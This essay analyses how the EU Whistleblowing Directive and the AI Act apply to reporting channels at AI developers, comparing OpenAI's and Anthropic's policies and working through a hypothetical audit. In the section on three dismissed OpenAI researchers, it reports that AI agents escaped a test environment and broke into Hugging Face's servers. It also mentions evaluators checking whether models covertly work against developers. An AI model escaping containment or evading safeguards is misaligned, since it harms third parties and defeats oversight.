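The clearest case involves serious incidents, for which the Code does set deadlines. Suppose the engineer in Dublin reports through the internal channel on Monday 7 September 2026 that someone has stolen the model's weights. A signatory has five days after becoming aware of a serious cybersecurity breach involving its model to send the AI Office a first report. If the company became aware when the engineer's report arrived, that deadline is Saturday 12 September. The Directive gives the company until 14 September to acknowledge the engineer's report. A handler who first opens the report on 14 September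 can still meet the Directive's deadline but has missed the Code's by two days.

The company would have a weak defence if it argued that it became aware only when somebody read the report, because it can hardly benefit when the people it designated to receive reports fail to look. Article 55 requires providers of models with systemic risk to report serious incidents "without undue delay", whether or not they have signed the Code. These providers should therefore have someone check the channel every day.

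A late acknowledgment can also be evidence of negligence. Suppose the engineer reports a missing safety test on 7 September, the company releases the model on 25 September, and it acknowledges the report on 1 October. The infringement is the inadequate evaluation, and the unread report helps to show that the company could have prevented it.

Finally, a company might conceal the delay. If it falsely tells the AI Office, in response to a question, that it acknowledges all safety reports within a week, it can be fined under Article 101. For a provider with a worldwide turnover of €2 billion, the maximum fine would be €60 million, or 3,000 times the basic German fine for having no channel.

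## What model providers' published whistleblowing policies show

In October 2024, OpenAI became the first leading AI developer to publish its internal whistleblowing policy, after a controversy over agreements that stopped former staff from criticising the company. It published a revised version in January 2026. AIWI's *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) called the revised version the most comprehensive public policy of any leading AI developer, though most of the others had published none.

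| Provider | Public whistleblowing policy | Date |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Full policy, with appendices for the EU and Ireland | 12 January 2026 |
| Anthropic | Policy on breaches of its own safety framework only | December 2025 |
| Google DeepMind | Not published | As of 27 January 2026 |
| Meta | Not published | As of 27 January 2026 |
| xAI | Not published | As of 27 January 2026 |
| Mistral | Not published | As of July 2025 |

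Any of the last four may have published a policy since. Mistral's entry is the oldest. It also matters most, because Mistral is a French company and French law requires it to have a reporting procedure. Google, Meta and Microsoft publish general codes of conduct that direct staff to a helpline, but such codes rarely specify who handles a report or when the person who made it will hear back.

Anthropic's policy covers suspected non-compliance with its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the company's safety commitments. AIWI's *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025) calls it partial for this reason. Under EU law, a breach of a company's own framework is not in itself a breach of the AI Act. An engineer who finds that Anthropic left a failed test out of its technical documentation might be able to use the policy if the framework also required the test, but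 one who notices that the summary of training content is missing probably could not.

Anthropic's *Voluntary Commitments* page also lists a form for reporting security flaws, a bug bounty programme and an email address for users with safety concerns. These are for outsiders and are not the internal channel that the Directive requires.

### OpenAI's policy next to the Directive

The *Raising Concerns Policy* of OpenAI (2026) is detailed enough to compare with the Directive point by point.

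| | OpenAI's policy | The Directive |
|---|---|---|
| Who may report | Employees, interns, contractors and others who provide services | The company's own workers; others if the company chooses |
| AI Act breaches | Not named, but the EU appendix covers "applicable EU law" | Covered since 2 August 2026 |
| Acknowledgment | Aim of two business days, for misconduct only | Seven days |
| Feedback | Update within 30 days, for misconduct only | Three months |
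| Recipient | The Compliance team | An impartial person or department |
| Anonymity | Yes, with two-way messages | Each state decides |
| Local arrangements | EU and Irish appendices; no local channel mentioned | A channel for each company with 50 or more workers |
| AI Office tool | Not mentioned | Information on reporting to EU bodies "where relevant" |

OpenAI offers more than the Directive requires on several points. Staff can report anonymously through its Integrity Line, by voice or in writing, and OpenAI says it cannot use metadata to identify them. The EU appendix protects all the groups in Article 4 of the Directive, including job applicants and former employees. It also covers good-faith reports where the interpretation of the law is uncertain. This would help an engineer who reports a dangerous model used only within the company, because it is unclear how far the AI Act applies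 to such models.

OpenAI's policy predates Article 87 by almost seven months, which may explain why it does not mention the AI Act, but it names California's law on frontier AI and links to the state attorney general's hotline. The EU appendix refers only to "competent national or EU authorities", although the AI Office's tool had been open for seven weeks when OpenAI issued the policy. The Irish appendix is more useful because it names three authorities and links to the Protected Disclosures Commissioner's guidance.

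The most important weakness in OpenAI's policy is that its deadlines apply only to reports of misconduct, which it separates from "AI Safety Concerns". AIWI praised the deadlines as a general improvement without mentioning this limit. For a safety concern, the policy sets no deadline for acknowledging the report or giving feedback. OpenAI promises to tell people who report anonymously when its review has ended, but does not say when that will be.

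Suppose the engineer in Dublin reports on Monday 7 September 2026 that the company left a failed safety test out of the model's documentation. If OpenAI treats the report as misconduct, the engineer can expect an acknowledgment by 9 September and an update by 7 October, both well within the Directive's limits. OpenAI's policy includes neither commitment for reports it treats as safety concerns. The report could fit either category, because misconduct includes violations of law related to the safe development or testing of AI, and the examples of safety concerns include gaps in red-teaming (attacking a model to find its weaknesses).

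The category also changes what the company looks into. For a safety concern, the review aims to establish whether the right people are making the decision with enough information, and OpenAI adds that this is not a formal investigation. The company could therefore find that senior managers knew about the failed test, discussed it and chose to omit it, and then close the case because the right people had decided. That would not be proper follow-up under the Directive, because a decision to break the law is a breach even if it is well informed.

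If the engineer's report concerns a suspected breach of the AI Act, OpenAI's duties under Irish law, including the statutory deadlines, apply however it categorises the report. But a handler who follows only the published policy could miss those deadlines. The engineer can reduce that risk by writing in the first line that the report concerns a suspected infringement of the AI Act.

California's SB 53 requires large AI developers to provide an anonymous internal channel and to give whistleblowers monthly updates during an investigation, whereas the Directive may require feedback only once, within three months. OpenAI's anonymous line dates from April 2024, before SB 53, and AIWI notes that OpenAI's policy does not commit the company to monthly updates.

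### Smaller problems in the EU appendix

The heading of the EU appendix limits it to member states "with 50 or more employees", whereas the Directive counts workers by legal entity. Read literally, the appendix would exclude a 35-person Munich branch of a Dublin company with 300 workers. People in small offices might also wrongly conclude from the heading that EU law does not protect them from retaliation.

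The appendix also describes the conditions for going public too loosely. It suggests that the law may protect a person who reported "internally and/or to a competent authority" and saw no appropriate action in time, but Article 15(1)(a) requires a report to an authority. An engineer who relied on OpenAI's wording and reported only internally before going public could lose the Directive's protection.

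The appendix makes Compliance the "impartial function" that oversees reports, which fits Article 9. OpenAI also checks for conflicts of interest before it assigns a case. But at the end of a misconduct investigation, the investigator reports to "the appropriate manager for alignment on outcome", and the policy does not specify who replaces a manager who is involved. AIWI found no separate procedure for cases against senior leaders and no way to appeal.

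AIWI had sent OpenAI its criticisms of the 2024 version and discussed them with the company, which replied that a revision was already under way. By AIWI's count, the new policy addresses 8 of its 13 recommendations at least in part. AIWI still advises staff to see an independent lawyer before they raise a serious concern internally. This advice is sensible because a company's promise not to retaliate may not be enforceable in court. AIWI cites research in which internal whistleblowers made up over 90 percent of retaliation cases under US federal laws, but this does not show that internal reporting is riskier, since most whistleblowers may well report internally.

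### Why a gap in a public policy does not prove a breach

A company must inform the people who may use its channel but need not inform the public. Measure 8.3 of the Code of Practice mentions publication only as an example, and France's Decree 2022-1284 treats online publication as one of several acceptable methods. OpenAI could therefore explain the AI Office's tool on its intranet, or give its Dublin staff a separate Irish policy with the correct deadlines, without outsiders seeing either.

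Someone who judged Anthropic's whistleblowing policy by its website alone would have marked as missing some protections that the company described in a survey. In that survey, conducted for Future of Life Institute's *Whistleblowing policies* (2025), Anthropic and xAI both answered that they had a policy but did not publish it. Anthropic's website at the time mentioned three channels and some confidentiality protections. According to Future of Life Institute's *Whistleblowing Policy Transparency* (2025), Anthropic's survey answers gave more detail, including who the policy covered and how it protected people who reported externally.

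The survey is also limited because the institute had to rely on the company's description. Readers should not give a company too much benefit of the doubt when it hasn't published its policy. A company that opens its channel to contractors, former employees or job applicants has a good reason to publish, because an intranet page does not reach them.

Mistakes in a public policy are better evidence than omissions. OpenAI's omission of the AI Office may have an innocent explanation, but any employee can read and rely on its imprecise description of public disclosure. A rule requiring staff to ask the legal department before contacting an authority would be similar evidence, but OpenAI's policy states that staff are always free to report to an outside authority without notifying the company first.

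### Grades in the AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), the latest edition of a regular index, appeared in July 2026 and covers nine AI companies. The institute collects evidence on 37 indicators in six areas, partly by surveying the companies. Independent reviewers then grade the companies from A+ (4.3 points) to F (0 points).

Whistleblowing has no separate grade in the main results. It most likely counts towards the governance and accountability area, which has four indicators. In the previous edition, from late 2025, the institute looked separately at whether a company published its whistleblowing policy, how good the policy was and how the company had treated people who spoke up.

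| Company | Governance and accountability | Overall |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | B | C+ |
| OpenAI | C | C |
| Google DeepMind | C- | C |
| Meta | D+ | D+ |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | D- |
| Z.ai | F | D- |
| xAI | F | F |
| DeepSeek | F | F |
| Mistral | F | F |

These grades are a poor measure of whistleblowing policies. Anthropic scored a full grade above OpenAI, although OpenAI had published the fuller policy. Other evidence in the same area, such as a company's legal structure or past treatment of staff, may explain the difference. Mistral's F does not show that the company lacks a whistleblowing channel.

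The evidence of how providers have treated people who raised concerns is also uneven. In late 2025 the Future of Life Institute listed a former Google director's complaint that he faced retaliation after reporting a supervisor's drinking at work. The case is reasonable evidence of whether it is safe to complain at Google, but weak evidence of how Google would treat a report on a model's safety. The institute found no incidents at DeepSeek or Z.ai, which could mean that nobody suffered retaliation or that nobody dared to speak publicly. Readers cannot tell which from the index.

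The same review found no new whistleblowing or retaliation incidents at OpenAI since the summer of 2025. The July 2026 grades do not reflect the dispute that followed in October.

### The dismissal of three safety researchers

Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three employees who worked on safety, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Korbak and Balesni had helped investigate an incident in which OpenAI's AI agents escaped from a test environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI had given METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, access to internal records about the incident, and Korbak was METR's technical contact at OpenAI.

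OpenAI says the three "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information", according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). It maintains that the dismissals had nothing to do with safety concerns or speaking out, and it told the public broadcaster NPR that each had broken its policies more than once. NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports that OpenAI also shared an internal memo in which a research leader wrote, "We do not terminate employees for raising concerns." The memo endorsed the recommendations the three had made to the company.

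The researchers dispute this. In a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies, Korbak, Wang and Balesni, in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, wrote that they had kept within their jobs and the norms of the time. Each described a different reason for the dismissal:

- **Korbak** was told that the problem was the way he communicated with METR. He received no details and nothing in writing, and responded that talking to METR was his job.
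- **Balesni** was told that he spoke too much to outside safety organisations, which he took as an accusation of leaking intellectual property. He denies sharing any. The letter adds that he removed sensitive details from material before passing it on.
- **Wang** was told that the reason was access to an executive's email. She had received the access for recruiting and had asked the IT department to remove it. When she opened a sensitive message by accident, she told the executive within minutes.

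All three deny having leaked information to *The Information*, a news outlet that had reported on one of OpenAI's models in September.

OpenAI has not disclosed specific reasons, so outsiders cannot judge who is right. Forlini (2026), in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, reported that the company did not link the dismissals to METR. The company gave NPR a slightly different account, in which the mishandling of information went beyond work with an outside evaluator. This seems to imply that such work was part of it. An employer may have good reasons not to discuss former staff in public. The researchers' account is also one-sided, and Wang's case, at least as she describes it, did not involve an evaluator.

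OpenAI's published policy does not settle the matter either. It prohibits retaliation against people who raise concerns in good faith, but lists "unauthorized disclosure to third parties" and improper system access as misconduct. Whether Korbak's messages to METR were unauthorised depends on instructions that are not public. According to Korbak and colleagues, OpenAI was still developing its internal rules on how staff may work with outside safety organisations when the investigation was under way. They asked the company to set these rules out clearly. The January 2026 policy does not cover such work. It promises to protect external reports made to regulators, law enforcement, legislators and similar public bodies, which do not include METR.

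### Contact with a private evaluator under the Directive

Public accounts do not establish where the three were employed, so it is unclear whether any national law based on the Directive could apply to them. Suppose instead that the invented engineer in Dublin gives METR the logs of the failed safety test, and the company dismisses them for it.

The Directive protects only reports of breaches, so the engineer would first need reasonable grounds to believe that the missing test infringed the AI Act. Much of what safety researchers tell an evaluator would not qualify. Discussing how to monitor a model's reasoning, for example, is ordinary technical work unless it reveals a suspected breach.

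If there was a suspected breach, the engineer would also have had to use one of the three protected routes. METR is neither an authority designated by a member state nor an EU body, so giving it the logs is not external reporting. It could be internal reporting if the company had authorised METR to receive staff reports, because Article 8(5) lets a third party run the channel, but hiring METR to investigate one incident does not give it that role. The engineer's argument would be stronger if managers had told staff to take their concerns about the incident to METR.

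The remaining option is public disclosure. The Directive's recitals list civil society organisations among the possible recipients of a public disclosure, and OpenAI's EU appendix gives the same example. The engineer could therefore argue that giving the information to a nonprofit such as METR counts. The company could reply that giving it confidentially to a single organisation does not put it in the public domain. Even if the engineer won that argument, the disclosure would still have to meet the conditions of Article 15. A test missing from a document would usually not be an imminent danger to the public interest, though a model that was breaking into other companies' systems might be.

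So the engineer would probably have no protection under the Directive for contacting METR. The court would not presume that the dismissal was retaliation, and the rule that lifts confidentiality agreements for protected reports would not apply. If the company had approved the contact, the engineer could still challenge the dismissal under ordinary employment law by arguing that there was no misconduct.

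The result would change if the engineer had also sent the same information to the AI Office or the company's own channel before the dismissal. Those reports would be protected, and the company would have to prove that it dismissed the engineer for duly justified reasons. Handing logs to METR without authorisation might be such a reason. A general reference to lost trust would hardly be enough.

National law can go further than the Directive, which protects only individuals as "facilitators". In France, a nonprofit organisation that helps someone make a report can also have that protection. French law would protect METR if it helped an engineer in Paris write to the AI Office, but it would not make METR a valid recipient of the report.

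*AI Whistleblowing Law* (Ganz and Koch, 2026), a guide to drafting such laws in the United States, recommends protecting evaluation organisations, their employees, and what safety researchers disclose as part of their normal work. The Directive covers people who work for a company's contractors, so an evaluator's staff in the EU could report a breach in their own name. But it has no rule for everyday exchanges between a company's researchers and an evaluator the company has invited in.

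A provider could fill much of this gap itself by authorising an evaluator in writing to receive internal reports and telling staff what they may share. The evaluator would have to meet the Directive's standards of independence and confidentiality. An engineer who then gave the evaluator evidence of a suspected breach would be using the internal channel, and the company would have seven days to make sure someone acknowledged the report.

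## How an auditor could check a provider's channel: a worked example

To find out whether a company kept the promises in its published policy when an engineer reported a missing safety test, an auditor has to look at dates, messages and case files inside the company. Article 14 of the Directive requires public authorities to review their reporting procedures at least every three years, but the Directive has no such rule for companies. An auditor therefore needs either the company's permission or legal powers. Suppose the invented provider gives permission, and an auditor examines its Dublin subsidiary, which has 300 workers.

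### A test for each duty

Some of the Directive's duties concern the design of the channel, such as having one at all and choosing an impartial handler. The deadlines and the duty to keep records concern its operation. The duty to follow up diligently concerns quality, which the auditor can judge only by reading files. It makes sense to report the results for design, operation and quality separately, because a company can have a well-designed hotline that nobody answers, or answer every report within a day without investigating any.

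| Part | Duty | Evidence | Test | What counts as failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Design | Have a channel for the company's own workers (Article 8) | Policy, hotline contract | Try to reach the channel from an ordinary employee's account | A worker cannot reach it, or only the parent company has one |
| Design | Keep unauthorised staff out (Article 9(1)(a)) | List of accounts that can open reports | Compare the list with the authorised handlers | Any other account can open a report |
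| Design | Designate an impartial handler (Article 9(1)(c)) | Appointment, reporting line, rules on conflicts of interest | Ask who would handle a report about the handler's own boss | Nobody else can take over |
| Design | Explain how to report externally (Article 9(1)(g)) | Intranet pages, policy | Look for the Irish authorities and the AI Office's tool | The information is missing, or staff need permission first |
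| Operation | Acknowledge within seven days (Article 9(1)(b)) | Time stamps | Count the days for every report | No acknowledgment by the seventh day |
| Operation | Give feedback within three months (Article 9(1)(f)) | Time stamps and the messages themselves | Count the days and read each message | Feedback is late, or gives no action or no reason |
| Operation | Record every report (Article 18) | Log, staff messages, tickets | Search for reports that are not in the log | Any report is missing |
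| Quality | Follow up diligently (Article 9(1)(d)) | Case files | Check whether the handler examined evidence that could settle the matter | The handler closed the case without examining any |
| Quality | Protect the reporting person's identity (Article 16) | Record of who opened each file, handler's messages | Trace who learned the name or could have deduced it | Someone unauthorised learned it without consent or a legal duty |

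The first row follows the Commission's view that a company of this size cannot rely on its parent's hotline.

An auditor can settle few of these tests from documents alone. A policy may restrict access to reports to the compliance team while the hotline software gives eleven IT administrators the same access. That is a failure even if none of them ever opened a report. A job title is also not enough to establish impartiality. At OpenAI, an auditor would look in each misconduct file for evidence of the promised check for conflicts of interest, and would ask who takes over when a report is about Compliance.

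An auditor needs to read the case files because whether a reply was on time doesn't show how well the handler investigated. In one Dublin file, the handler replied on time, after 40 days, that the company had looked into the missing test and found no problem. The only evidence in the file is an email in which the head of the testing team says everything is in order. In another, the handler compared the test records with the technical documentation, found the gap and had it corrected, but wrote to the engineer eleven days late.

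Two people should read each file separately and answer the same questions. What did the person allege? What evidence could confirm or refute the allegation, and did the handler or someone with the technical knowledge examine it? Did the company then do what it told the person it would? The readers will sometimes disagree about what counts as diligent, since the Directive doesn't define the word, and the auditor should publish how often they did.

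### The Dublin log

The auditor opens the log on 1 February 2027 and finds 24 reports received in 2026. The company acknowledged 22 of them on time, or 91.7 percent. Feedback was due on only 22 reports, because the other two arrived in December and their three-month deadlines have not yet passed. The company gave feedback on time for 20 of those 22, or 90.9 percent.

One of the two late replies is late only on a strict reading. The company acknowledged the 7 September report on 1 October and replied on 20 December. Read literally, Article 9 lets the late acknowledgment extend the deadline, so the reply would be on time and the rate would be 95.5 percent. The auditor here uses the strict reading. An auditor should choose which reading to use before opening the log, and state it next to the result.

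The auditor then searches staff messages and the ticketing system, where engineers record faults and tasks, for concerns that should have been in the log. The search finds five. All five are now due an acknowledgement and feedback, and none has received either.

| | The log alone | The log and the five missing reports |
|---|---|---|
| Reports | 24 | 29 |
| Acknowledged in time | 22 (91.7%) | 22 (75.9%) |
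| Feedback due | 22 | 27 |
| Feedback in time | 20 (90.9%) | 20 (74.1%) |

About one report in four went without a timely reply, although the log alone suggested one in twelve.

### Why missing reports matter more than late ones

If the company had acknowledged its two late reports on time, its on-time acknowledgement rate across all 29 reports would have been 82.8 percent. If it had instead logged the five missing reports and acknowledged them on time, the rate would have been 93.1 percent.

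These figures understate the difference for the people involved. A late report still has a handler who must eventually decide what to do, but nobody is responsible for a report that was never logged, so the allegation may go unchecked while the company releases the model. Reports are probably more likely to go missing when they criticise a decision by the manager who receives them, because that manager has a reason not to pass them on. A company that judges its handlers only by punctuality also gives them a reason to leave difficult reports out of the log.

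The search gets harder as time passes. According to a recital of the Code of Practice (in the Future of Life Institute's online copy), information about what could have led to a serious incident is often dispersed, and may be "lost, overwritten, or fragmented" by the time the company learns of the incident. A concern raised in an old chat thread can disappear in the same way.

The auditor also needs to estimate how many reports the search missed. Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by marking and releasing one catch, then checking what share of a second catch is marked. In Dublin, two reviewers could apply the same method by searching separately. Suppose each finds four unlogged reports and three of these are the same, so that together they have found five. The estimated total is 4 × 4 ÷ 3, or about 5.3, which suggests that they missed very few. The estimate is rough with such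 small numbers, and it assumes that the two searches are independent. Neither search would find a concern that someone raised only in a corridor.

### When an informal message counts as a report

The EU's consolidated text of the Directive defines a report as the "oral or written communication of information on breaches", and information includes reasonable suspicions. The person does not have to fill in a form, cite a law or mention whistleblowing. The company will probably object that a chat message is not a report, but the definition gives that objection little support.

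A better argument for the company is that the message did not go through its internal channel. Article 7 refers to reporting through internal channels and procedures, and the seven days run from receipt, so a remark to a colleague at the next desk is unlikely to start that period. Under Article 12(3), an official at a public authority who receives a report but is not a handler must promptly forward it to the handlers unchanged, but Article 9 has no matching rule for companies.

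A company's own policy can fill the gap by naming managers as recipients of reports. OpenAI, for example, lets staff report misconduct to a manager, human resources, the legal department or Compliance, and expects managers to escalate issues promptly. If the Dublin company had the same policy, a message to a manager would have reached a recipient the company had chosen, and the company would find it difficult to argue that it had not received the report.

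The same policy shows how reports can go unlogged without bad intent. Staff are to pass on misconduct concerns they cannot resolve, which implies that a manager who can resolve one need not pass it on. OpenAI recommends normal business channels, such as launch discussions, for most safety concerns, and few people would think to log concerns raised there. Agency staff and other outside workers are to go to their own employer first if the matter is not urgent and does not involve OpenAI employees. An auditor would have to search all these places.

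Still, engineers at an AI developer write about failed tests all day, and logging every such message would bury the handlers. A message should count if it contains facts or a reasonable suspicion, if these point to a broken rule and not just to a fault that the team is already fixing, and if it reached someone who should have dealt with it or passed it on. The five messages in Dublin might be these:

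- An engineer tells a manager in a chat that a failed test is missing from the technical documentation.
- A ticket warns that contractors can copy the model's weights, and the security team closes it without doing anything.
- A tester writes to human resources that a supervisor ordered the deletion of test results.
- A departing employee explains in an exit interview that the public summary of training content leaves out a large source.
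- Someone objects in a launch meeting that nobody has assessed a known risk, and the minutes record the objection but no answer.

A message that the launch "feels rushed" would not count, because it contains no information on a breach. The exit interview and the launch meeting are debatable cases, because neither is an obvious place to make a report. Without them, the company's rates would be 22 of 27 for acknowledgments (81.5 percent) and 20 of 25 for feedback (80 percent). Those rates are still well below the figures from the log, so the auditor can give the results with and without the two cases and leave open whether they count as reports.

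### What a random sample leaves open

An auditor can read 24 files in full. A hotline for a group with tens of thousands of workers may receive hundreds of reports a year, so the auditor will probably sample them.

Suppose the auditor picks 30 reports at random from a large log and finds none late. Some of the others may still be late. If the true late rate were 9.5 percent, the chance of picking 30 punctual reports in a row would be 0.905 multiplied by itself 30 times:

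0.905^30 ≈ 0.05

If 9.5 percent of replies were late, a sample of 30 reports with none late would turn up about one time in twenty. The auditor can therefore say with 95 percent confidence only that the late rate is no higher than about 9.5 percent. Dividing three by the sample size gives a quick approximation, here 10 percent. To lower the limit to 5 percent, the auditor needs 59 reports with none late, and to lower it to 1 percent, 299. A single late reply among the 30 raises the limit to about 14.9 percent.

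The calculation assumes that the log is much larger than the sample. If the log contained only 60 reports and all 30 in the sample were on time, the upper limit would be four late reports among the other 30, or 6.7 percent of the total.

A sample from the log, however large, cannot reveal a report that was never logged. The auditor in Dublin read every entry and still had a mistaken view of the channel until the search. An auditor with one spare day should search staff messages before enlarging the sample.

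### Names, deleted records, privilege and empty logs

Under Article 16, an outside auditor must not be told who made a report unless that person consents, and the exception for official investigations and court proceedings does not cover a private audit. In a small team, blacking out names may not be enough to hide who made the report.

To check the deadlines, however, the auditor does not need to know the subject of a report. The hotline operator can export a list with only each report's case number and the times of receipt, acknowledgment and feedback. An outside operator's time stamps are also more credible than a spreadsheet in which the company's own handler could have backdated an entry. The time stamps cover only messages that came through the hotline, so the auditor has to get the dates of other messages from the email or chat system.

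Judging diligence without names is harder. The auditor can choose case numbers at random and have the handler redact those files. If a redacted file shows too little to judge, the auditor can ask the reporting person, through the handler, for permission to read more of it. People who were satisfied with the outcome may be more likely to agree, so the auditor should include the number of refusals in the result.

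Searching staff messages exposes more people, and data protection law limits it too. The auditor could write the search terms and watch an authorised handler run them. The auditor would see the number of hits, and the handler would then redact the relevant messages. Under this arrangement the company's own handler decides what is relevant, so an outside firm would be a better choice if the company has properly authorised it.

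Deletion is easier to work around. Under Article 18, companies may not keep reports for longer than necessary, so an audit in 2030 might find nothing from 2026. Yearly audits mostly avoid this problem. The company can also keep a file with one line for each deleted case, giving the dates, a broad category and the outcome, as long as nobody could work out from it who was involved. To show that it has not altered the file, the company can send the auditor a digital fingerprint of it every month, which is a short code computed from the contents. The code does not reveal the contents, but it will no longer match if anyone changes them.

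Article 3 of the Directive leaves legal professional privilege intact, so a company that has its lawyers investigate a report can often refuse to show what they found. Privilege should rarely cover the acknowledgment and the feedback, because the company sent both to the reporting person. For the investigation, the handler can keep a separate factual list of the records examined and the people interviewed. If the company still withholds eight of the 24 files, the auditor should report the diligence result as covering only the other 16.

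An empty log is the hardest to interpret, since staff may have had nothing to report or may be avoiding the channel. The company's size helps a little in distinguishing the two. If every 100 workers made one report a year on average, a company with 300 workers would receive no reports in about 5 percent of years, and one with 60 workers in about 55 percent. This rate is only an assumption, since no reliable average exists for AI developers.

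An anonymous survey can reveal reports that are missing from the log. If twelve Dublin workers say they reported a suspected breach to the company last year but the log is empty, the log is incomplete, unless all twelve misunderstood the question. The auditor can also send simulated reports, one through the hotline and one to a manager, and check whether each receives an acknowledgment within seven days. The company should authorise these tests in writing, because the Directive provides penalties for people who knowingly report false information. The simulated reports should not accuse a real person. They can show how quickly the company responds and whether managers forward reports, but they are less useful for testing diligence, since a diligent handler would soon discover that the events never happened.

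### Who could carry out the audit

| Auditor | Access | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Internal audit | Company systems and, if authorised, case files | Works for the company and seldom publishes |
| Hired auditor | Whatever the contract allows, normally without names | The company pays and sets the scope |
| National authority | Names as well, where the law requires disclosure | Few authorities check channels routinely |
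| Evaluators placed inside the company | Models, technical records and some staff | Current agreements are about models |

Internal auditors are the cheapest option and can search messages without taking data out of the company. But auditors in Dublin might answer to the San Francisco executives whom the whistleblowers' reports are about, so they should deliver their findings to a board committee.

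A hired auditor's result is more useful to outsiders, provided the contract fixes the tests in advance and lets the auditor publish what the company withheld. The auditor should not be the firm that runs the hotline, because that firm would be checking its own replies. A provider that has signed the Code of Practice could also give a good result to the AI Office as evidence of a healthy risk culture.

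A national authority is the only one of the four that may be able to see names without consent, and it can act on what it finds. But Ireland has no inspectorate for internal channels, so an official check would probably follow a complaint or form part of a criminal investigation. For a yearly check, a hired auditor who works with internal audit and reports to the board seems most practical.

### Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

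In autumn 2026, two providers began letting outside evaluators work inside their companies. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had promised this in September. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) quotes him as saying that the evaluators would "verify adherence to safety practices and commitments", disclose incidents and contribute to judging how well models are aligned. That wording is broad enough to cover a reporting channel, especially since Anthropic has published a policy for reporting breaches of its own safety framework.

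Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a METR team had started to receive "employee-like access". *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026) reports that the team's six researchers have company laptops, office space and roughly the same tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors. Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with them as they would with colleagues. Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes, but it can require redactions in narrow categories defined in advance, and METR may say publicly whether it finds them justified.

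The team examines Anthropic's models, safety practices and risk management, and the terms do not appear to mention internal reporting channels. Employee-like access would not include the case files, because an ordinary employee has no right to read a colleague's report. METR could still learn a good deal by asking staff whether they know about the channel and, if they have used it, what happened.

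Redactions have already limited what outsiders can check. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI speeds up Anthropic's own research. METR could publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. In *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, the company's letter to a British parliamentary committee, White (2026) accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work". Redactions should limit an audit of a reporting channel less, since the number of late acknowledgments would not help a competitor build a better model. But Anthropic can redact material under attorney-client privilege, which may include the investigation files an auditor needs to judge diligence.

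Gyges argues that METR cannot be a meaningful check on Anthropic. METR acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and in Gyges's view the rules for accountants would probably disqualify it. Gyges also objects that Anthropic can revoke whatever authority METR has. The criticism predates the October terms, but it can still be made of a voluntary arrangement. It matters little for the deadline tests, because anyone with the operator's time stamps can repeat the arithmetic. The evaluator's independence matters a great deal, however, in deciding whether a handler investigated properly, because two honest readers may differ on that.

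OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* followed on 16 November with four assessors. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes the scope of each:

- Apollo Research assesses whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI's safeguards would detect it.
- Goodfire analyses what happens inside models during training.
- METR looks for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run and plans a further test of its monitoring.
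- Transluce reviews the company's alignment evaluations.

None of these covers how OpenAI handles reports from staff. The assignments are also short. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working for four months, and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week pilot starting in early December. Transluce says its access is not "employee-like". It can request more access during the pilot, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce will publish what it requested and what OpenAI declined, and an auditor of a reporting channel would benefit from the same arrangement.

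Other terms would have to change before anyone could audit a channel under such an agreement. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, says that no assessor has access to the company's internal Slack, its messaging tool. Without that access, an auditor could hardly do the search that found the five missing reports in Dublin. NPR also reports that when an employee whom OpenAI has not approved in advance approaches Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Under that rule, such an employee could not tell the auditor in confidence that Compliance had ignored a report.

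Under the terms Mowshowitz quotes, Apollo also cannot publish information from its discussions with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. This may be a reasonable safeguard against misunderstandings in technical findings, but in a channel audit it would let the company decide whether to confirm complaints about itself. Apollo may, however, disclose that OpenAI refused. OpenAI told NPR that no standards for embedded evaluations exist yet, that it expects to deepen these relationships, and that assessors can ask to speak to more employees.

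Transluce will give its complete findings to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board and can take concerns to it directly. This part of the arrangement would suit a channel audit well, and the auditor could do the same with the reporting persons' identities removed. The auditor could also publish the counts and the list of what the company withheld.

Embedded evaluators could also help without a change to their scope. When they find a serious fault in a safety test, they can ask the team whether anyone had already noticed it. If someone had, and the handler finds no report of it in the log, the auditor knows where to start looking for missing reports.
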